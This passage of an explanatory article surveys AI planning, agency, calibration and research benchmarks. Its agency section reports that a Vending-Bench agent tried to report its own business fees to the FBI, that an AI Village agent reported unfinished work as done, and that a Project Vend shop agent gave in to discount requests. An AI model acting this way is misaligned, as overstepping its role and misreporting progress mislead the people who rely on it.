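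Even so, the blanket claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer holds for this kind of problem. A checker is as useful as ever, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and a user without a checker wouldn't know which ones. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (February 2026) still described models' planning abilities as contested, but the failures it cites come from studies published between 2023 and 2025.

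### Sliding tiles

Two studies published within weeks of Corrêa's first results reached much more pessimistic conclusions. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none needs more than 31 moves. A simple search program can solve any of them, so the researchers tested what the models could do without code.

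In one test, four models attempted the same 50 sliding-tile puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle at most under any prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. The most common error for both was an invalid move, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the gap, and a model that loses track of the board will plan its next moves from the wrong position.

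GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% with feedback and retries, but each solved puzzle took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average. After a failure, the model could make up to three more attempts from the last valid position, with a description of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution.

The researchers then told the models which moves were allowed. At each turn, a model received the current board, its own previous move and a list of valid moves, and had to choose a move from the list. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every game, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually avoided loops but reached the limit of 50 moves. In 47 moves, it typically got only about six steps closer to the solution by a standard measure of distance.

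Schepanowski and Ling blame weak planning, which probably explains some of the failure. A player that found a shortest solution from each new board would never loop, even without remembering earlier boards. But the set-up also made the task harder by showing the models only one previous move, so they couldn't detect a return to a position from four moves earlier. Oddly, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles when it wrote out a whole solution but none when it had more help. Asking for a single move may have led it to look less far ahead. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of poor planning from those of missing memory, which a better harness could have supplied.

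### A corridor with one box

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make it unsolvable. *SokoBench* (2026), by Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, uses a much simpler version, a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player solves it by moving in the same direction the right number of times.

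DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B each made eight attempts at every corridor in a test with corridors 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations. Accuracy fell steadily once a solution took more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed in the longest corridors. They often repeated the same piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

The corridor result shows a weakness in reading the map and keeping count, although Monti and colleagues describe it as a limit on planning ahead. They themselves think the main cause is that models miscount the squares, which are printed as long rows of identical symbols. There is also hardly anything to plan in the corridor, because only one direction is useful and no early choice can spoil a later one.

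Their second experiment supports that explanation. They gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planner and asked the model only to describe the corridor in the planner's formal language. This should have removed any weakness in planning, yet accuracy improved only modestly. The 320 runs produced just seven syntax errors. In most failures, the model described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved the wrong problem.

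This also seriously limits external checkers in practice. A validator can prove that a plan fits the description it receives, but not that the description is accurate. If the claims agent tells a scheduling program that the computer department needs three days when it needs three weeks, the program will approve a schedule that can't work.

Early moves do matter in full Sokoban puzzles. Monti and colleagues cite earlier results in which o1-preview solved about 10–12% of these puzzles alone and 43% with outside software. Such software therefore helps much more when the search itself is the hard part.

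Neither puzzle study covers a model from 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro could hardly solve an 8-puzzle but solved 155 competition problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, so a model's result on one puzzle is a poor predictor of its general planning ability.

### When the best next step is a bad start

A plan made entirely of reasonable steps can still fail if the first step closes off a better route. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that this is the characteristic weakness of language-model agents. They say an agent that reasons step by step picks whatever looks best now instead of planning, which would mean comparing where its options lead.

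An agent that always chooses the option that looks best at the moment can provably do arbitrarily badly. Suppose option A looks slightly better than option B, but A leads to a dead end and B leads to a reward of 100. The agent chooses A and gets nothing. Raising B's reward to a million wouldn't change that choice, so there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. Keeping several promising paths open, a method called beam search, can also fail, because enough attractive dead ends can crowd out B. Looking one step further ahead solves the problem in this example.

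To test the idea, the researchers had agents answer questions by following links between facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They set traps, which were first links that looked relevant but led away from the answer:

| Method | Fell into the trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
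| Short look ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues propose FLARE, a method that simulates possible continuations about three steps deep before each action and has a model compare their outcomes. It uses these comparisons to score each possible first action, takes the best one, and plans again from the new state. On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. It uses more computation per step, but Wang and colleagues found that beam search, even when given more tokens, stopped improving at a lower accuracy than FLARE's.

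The experiments are good evidence that looking ahead helps. The proof is less informative about language models than it sounds, because it assumes that the agent's score for an action needn't reflect the future at all. A reasoning model can write "if we train people on Monday, the form won't be ready" before it chooses, and its choice then takes the future into account. Wang and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, none of them trained in long reasoning.

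One of the FLARE paper's own comparisons suggests that agents can learn much of the benefit of looking ahead through reinforcement learning, at least on tasks like those they trained on. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a standard agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and the same kind of agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search.

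### From making plans to running a shop

The planning competition's problems have a single agent, actions that always work and a complete description of the current state. The claims office in May has none of these. The computer department may not reply, staff may ignore the new form, and the agent may not hear about either. Agency here means the ability to pursue a purpose under such conditions. It includes choosing sub-goals, noticing failures and recovering from them, and keeping to the original purpose throughout.

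Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests how well AI agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Typically, an agent misread a delivery date, tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived, and then drew increasingly strange conclusions from the mistake. In one run, the agent decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

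The breakdowns had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause. The agents failed to check a mistaken belief and recover from it. Newer models have done much better. In February 2026 results on the second version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year.

In Project Vend, the trial that AISI cited as a failure to make a profit, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent sold goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Some of these mistakes came from missing tools, since the agent had no good records of costs or customers. But the agent also failed to keep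 to the shop's purpose when it agreed to nearly every request for a discount.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better records and a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Because the model and the harness changed together, it's unclear from the trial how much each contributed. Employees could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals, and better bookkeeping wouldn't prevent that.

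The AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. In its first experiment, in spring 2025, four agents chose a charity and raised about $2,000. The agents usually found it easy to choose sub-goals, such as making web pages, posting on social media and sending emails. They lost most of their time to trouble using the computer, because they misread screens, clicked in the wrong place and struggled to share documents. They also sometimes reported unfinished work as done, which misled the other agents.

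OSWorld 2.0 measures computer use more systematically, on tasks in ordinary desktop software. In the paper that introduced it in June 2026, 20.6% of tasks ended in full success. Later announcements often give higher scores that include credit for partly finished tasks, so they aren't comparable with that figure. An agent that did four-fifths of every task and finished none would score 80% with partial credit and 0% without it. Neither measure distinguishes between misreading the screen, forgetting an instruction and planning badly, so a low score isn't by itself evidence of poor planning.

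The Remote Labor Index comes closest to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation, video and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than about 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

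That score is now too old to describe current models, but the rejected work is still informative. Some files were corrupt or missing, some projects were incomplete, and many were finished but looked amateurish. Corrupt files suggest trouble with tools. Ugly animations and mismatched drawings of the same building suggest a problem at least partly with perception, since an agent that can't judge how its work looks has no reason to fix it, however good its plan was.

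## Do models know what they do not know?

A freelancer who suspects that a drawing is wrong can check it before sending it to the client. An agent can do the same only if it has some indication of which parts of its work are likely to be wrong. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, covers part of this. Suppose three agents answer the same ten questions about insurance policies, and each gets six right:

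| Agent | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| B | 100% on five, 20% on the other five | 5 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Yes |
| C | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 | No, 30 points too confident |

A and B are both calibrated, but only B's confidence helps the manager, because it shows her which five answers to check. A useful system must therefore also separate its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. Ten questions are too few to measure either property. An agent with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get exactly eight of the ten right only 30% of the time, and six or fewer 12% of the time.

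Confident errors do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. A person may notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, while an agent may already have sent a payment. Suppose a wrong payment costs $400 to fix, and asking the manager costs $20 of her time. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If it is right 80% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 97%, it will pay without asking, and its mistakes will cost an average of $80 per payment, compared with $20 for asking.

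### Why training on text produces errors

Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their theory explains why pre-training leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. It starts from an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that produced only true birthdays would give true ones a high probability and false ones a low probability, so anyone could use its probabilities to sort true statements from false. If nothing in the training text makes that sorting possible, the model can't reliably produce true birthdays either. In symbols,

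$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is how often its probabilities misclassify statements when half are true and half are random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false responses. For one person's birthday there are 364 false dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny.

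The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely and the total probability of those same responses in the training text. Pre-training tends to shrink $\delta$, because whenever it is above zero, scaling the model's probabilities for those responses up or down would improve its predictions. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large and it would be very bad at predicting text.

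For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory estimates a minimum error rate from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, but with a billion training examples the minimum is still about 19%, minus $\delta$.

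The theorem doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The rarity of facts also doesn't explain every error. Models often invent references to books and articles, though most publications appear in several places online. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests this happens because neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

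The theory also has to define what counts as an error. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counted something as a fact only if the source documents could contain it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that wasn't in Wikipedia. The newer version can count any set of plausible texts as errors, so it can use the ordinary meaning of "false".

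### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer.

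They propose telling the model in the question how confident it should be before it answers, then grading it accordingly. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect to score $p-L(1-p)$ if it answers:

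| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 70% sure should decline and one that is 80% sure should answer. The costs in the claims office give a threshold of 95%, which means a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer.

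The *Nature* version tests how much the stated penalty matters, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. These are the average scores when a wrong answer costs 1 point:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The models' weights were the same in both columns, so the improvement shows how much of the problem came from not telling them the penalty for a wrong answer. But when that penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero even though the question stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question.

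Some of that failure may still come from incentives, because one line in a prompt may not undo a habit of guessing that training has rewarded for months. The rest comes from limited ability. A scoring rule can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data, and although it can make a model more cautious, caution alone won't help the model tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

Training can also damage a model's existing calibration. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and much less so after reinforcement learning.

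### Scores when wrong answers count

The company Artificial Analysis built a test that penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models have no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

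$$100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, a 0 would have placed fourth among 36 models. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 got more questions right, 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so it scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

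Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33 by April 2026, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

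The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable 5.1 got their scores, and how they would have done with other penalties:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 45 | 2 |

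Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it gives a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. Carbon's record would be much safer for an agent that pays claims without supervision. Fable 5.1 might have declined more often if the prompt had stated a higher penalty, so the last row shows the result its current behaviour would produce, not the best it could do.

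A model's knowledge and its willingness to decline questions it cannot answer can improve separately. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of its time, 57% according to Artificial Analysis, but its overall score of 20 means that when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time instead of declining. A low rate of wrong answers does not prove that a model is useful, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question.

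Developers now have somewhat more reason to care whether their models guess when unsure. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. If a model gets 60% right and declines the rest, another guess would raise its expected total only if the guess had more than about a 56% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, a guess with any chance of being right would raise the expected score.

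### Questions without answers and other people's beliefs

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, but a claims agent also gets questions that don't. A colleague may ask when a customer cancelled her policy, though she never did. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of such questions, with false assumptions, missing details, outdated information or answers that nobody knows. Among the 20 leading models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields they were trained on.

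A likely reason is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that have answers, so models get no practice in recognising problems that don't. o1-preview showed the same weakness on impossible planning problems. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the fact that Carbon will decline to answer suggests that developers can train models to hold back, although declining to recall an obscure fact is different from noticing that a question makes no sense.

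*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined the internal states of reasoning models and concluded that they represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to decline unsolvable ones. If that is right, part of the failure is that this signal doesn't reliably affect the answer, which is probably easier to fix than a missing signal.

An agent also has to distinguish what is true from what somebody believes. Suppose a customer claims for flood damage because she wrongly believes her policy covers it. The agent has to record her belief correctly, since an honest mistake isn't fraud. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests this with 13 kinds of task. In some, the model has to judge whether a statement is true. In others, it has to say what the user or a named person (James or Mary) believes, or reason about what one person knows of another's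 knowledge. Each task has one version with a true statement and one with a false statement.

If a user says "I believe the policy covers floods" and asks whether she believes it, the answer is yes, whatever the policy says. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found with their KaBLE benchmark that models often failed to confirm such a belief when it was false. The models may not have clearly distinguished belief from fact, or they may have taken the question as a request to check the policy. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) investigates this by replacing "believe" with other expressions, 18 verbs in all, and by telling models that they must, may or must not check the facts. The wording affected the results, so KaBLE's original results, which used only "believe", are weak evidence that models can't represent a false belief. The failures still matter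 in practice because customers won't choose their verbs to suit the model.

### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

Models correct their mistakes much more easily with outside feedback, such as a validator's error report. Without it, GPT-4 made its solutions to graph-colouring problems worse when it tried to revise them.

The *Nature* study by Kalai and colleagues includes a more successful kind of self-check. The model answers a question twice, independently. The same model then compares the two answers, and the system gives the first answer if they agree and declines if they don't. Nobody tells the model which answers are right. The approximate effects on SimpleQA follow from the published scores:

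| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and only a seventh of the right ones. Declining at random would have removed equal shares of both. The models' answers therefore contain information about which of them are likely to be wrong, but extracting it requires a second attempt and a comparison.

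Asking a model the same question twice and comparing its answers is a useful check when its errors vary. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If two attempts agree, the shared answer is right about 96% of the time. If the model always makes the same mistake, the figure drops to 69%.

This check can detect an error, but it never finds the right answer to a question that the model got wrong. A model can sometimes find it by working in a different way. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Spelling works because the word itself contains the evidence, but a model cannot use reasoning to recover a birthday that was never recorded.

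### Is there anything there to know?

Some critics think that all this measures the wrong thing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models don't form beliefs at all, so they have none to check. They compare the stages of human judgement with what a model does and find seven differences:

| Difference | People | Language models, on this view |
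|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in whole situations | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
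| Value | Care about the consequences | Predict the next token |

Their central argument is that a language model writes by taking a random walk. At each step it picks the next token according to its probabilities, and nothing in that procedure marks a continuation as true or false. Larger models have better probabilities but use the same procedure, so they argue that more scale wouldn't help.

This accurately describes the output step, but not how the model arrives at the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also speak one word at a time. Sampling is no obstacle to good judgement if the model gives "I don't know" a high probability mainly when its other answers would be wrong, and measurement can show whether it does.

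The measurements contradict the paper's strongest claim, that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely". Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a sentence such as "I'm not sure" has no confidence signal behind it. But the four models in the *Nature* study declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, and comparing two answers removed far more errors than right answers. Carbon declines or only partly answers more than a third of the AA-Omniscience questions and gets over 90% of the others right. A weaker claim, that models monitor themselves unreliably and often too confidently, fits the evidence well.

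The critics say that tools and retrieval make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing", but this is too dismissive of an agent that can act on what it finds. They argue that human judgement stays honest because the world corrects it, and a programming agent that runs its code, sees it fail and changes it is corrected in the same way. This correction happens in the agent as a whole and not in the model's weights, but people also rely on instruments, records and colleagues to find their errors.

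An agent with tools still needs to know what it doesn't know. It has to recognise when to search, and the claims agent didn't when the roofing firm's invoice arrived. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models may call tools they don't need and ignore ones they do. An agent also needs some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym means in the field. And if the search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

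Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" for a situation in which fluent text replaces evaluation, and they say it would persist even if the answers were accurate. This part of the argument is mostly about the people who use AI. A claims manager who approves every letter because it reads well has stopped judging, even if the letters are right, and she will be unprepared when one is wrong. That is a good reason to worry about offices that rely on a person to catch errors. But a defect that never shows up in a system's errors gives no reason to expect AI capabilities to grow more slowly.

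## Can AI find out something new when there is no answer key?

Measuring calibration requires an answer key to mark each answer right or wrong, and a researcher with an open question doesn't have one. In 2025, most of the experts AISI interviewed called the lack of original insight a major shortcoming of AI systems. AISI also noted that agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled old ideas or followed uninteresting ones. A year later, an OpenAI model had produced hundreds of claimed solutions to open problems in mathematics, while agents working on open questions in AI research had done badly. Much of the difference probably comes from how easily a computer can check the work in each field.

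### Checking an attempt and repeating it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can check whether a result is correct. The program runs software tests on code, and for most mathematics problems it compares the result with the known answer. AI systems have improved fastest in coding and mathematics.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that automatic checking isn't enough and that a field must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run a great many attempts from the same starting point. In coding, a thousand agents can each try to add the same missing feature to identical copies of a program. Using a website is often just as easy to check, since an agent either ordered the right item or didn't. But a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout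 page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason computer use has improved more slowly than coding.

Repetition matters because it is hard to tell from one result which action caused it. Suppose an opening letter raises the chance of settling a disputed insurance claim from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,560 cases with the letter and another 1,560 without it. A simulator might run them all overnight, but an office with one such dispute a week would need 60 years.

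The contrast between coding and computer use doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Patel himself mentions that models see much less high-quality training material that combines text with images, and that video quickly fills the context window. He also expects computer use to improve a lot once agents can program the imitation websites themselves.

Other fields meet one condition and not the other:

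| Field | Can a program check the result? | Can developers repeat attempts cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes, with tests | Yes |
| Computer use | Often | Only on imitation websites |
| Winning a court case | Yes, but the verdict may take years | No |
| Building a business | Profits are measurable, but only after years | No |
| Writing an essay | No, it takes human judges | Yes |

Court cases and businesses support Patel's point, because they have fairly clear results and still make poor training exercises. Essays fit it less well, because language models write competently even though no program can reliably pick the best of the thousands of essays a model can write in a day. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. Models can therefore become competent without automatic checks, and the two conditions seem to matter more for getting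 beyond the human examples they learned from.

AI companies are betting that skills their models learn in fields with checkable answers will carry over to other fields. Patel considers this an open question. Research is a good place to test it because research combines engineering that a program can check with decisions that it can't.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses,

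$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same formula covers comets, tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. The model predicted orbits very accurately. They then applied their "inductive bias probe", which gives a model a small amount of information about a related task and tests how it extrapolates. A model that had organised its knowledge around gravity should have tended towards Newton's forces, but this one didn't. When the researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

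Failing to learn the law matters in practice, since models that did better on such probes also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. But the experiment provides little evidence about what a current language model could discover. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the transformer was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It also argues that a network's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its design and training, guide which laws it learns. If so, the failure may be specific to one design and not common to transformers in general. The experiment is better evidence that a benchmark that scores only predictions can't show whether a system has found the rules behind them.

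### Five steps of an inquiry

Two benchmarks from February 2026 test AI agents on research whose results can be scored. AIRS-Bench sets 20 machine-learning tasks from published papers, and the agents in its first tests beat the best human result on four. ResearchGym keeps the data and scoring software from five published papers but removes the researchers' new method. An agent using GPT-5 improved on the older methods supplied with the task in only 1 of 15 runs. The models tested are now old, and in both benchmarks the agent doesn't have to decide what to measure, which is one of the hardest decisions in research.

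In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agents. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote them to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own use, separate computing credits, and web access.

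The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. An inquiry can be divided into choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, updating on the result and judging what is important, and the experiment shows which of these went wrong.

It doesn't test whether the agents can choose a question, because the human researchers supplied both questions. The agents' hypotheses were good, and both reviewers recognised them as similar to their own first ideas.

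The agents tested their hypotheses poorly, using small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. In the table project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents gave too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong criticism. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but chose one after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats to experiments they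 should have replaced.

Part of the same problem was that the agents judged importance poorly. The AI reviews included many of the human reviewers' objections, but they mixed the fatal ones with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, and people had to step in for only one technical fault. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their more attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them.

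Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, and nobody tested whether a human team could have done better in six days. But a lack of time or money can't fully explain the agents' failures, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

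### Open problems that a computer can check

An open problem in mathematics has no answer key, but a computer can check a proposed proof. If a mathematician or a model writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for this purpose, the software checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. In AI research and biology, results usually can't be checked when nobody already knows the answer.

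Epoch AI used Lean to build a test from the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, chose 68 that were difficult, important and still unsolved in August. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access, but could search an offline library of mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems had known answers.

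Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more problems. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, because nobody could tell in advance which problems Astra could solve.

The score probably understates how often Astra can find a correct argument, because Astra also had to write the argument in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. Most of those lines were needed to prove a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

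By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's current page, *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. These results show that AI can solve a good number of such problems, but they can't be used as a success rate because the methods and budgets behind them are mostly unknown.

### 722 manuscripts and the work of checking them

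OpenAI published that release on 6 October. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release within days. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them.

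One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. A subtle error is unlikely, because the proof has a Lean version whose statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, and somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

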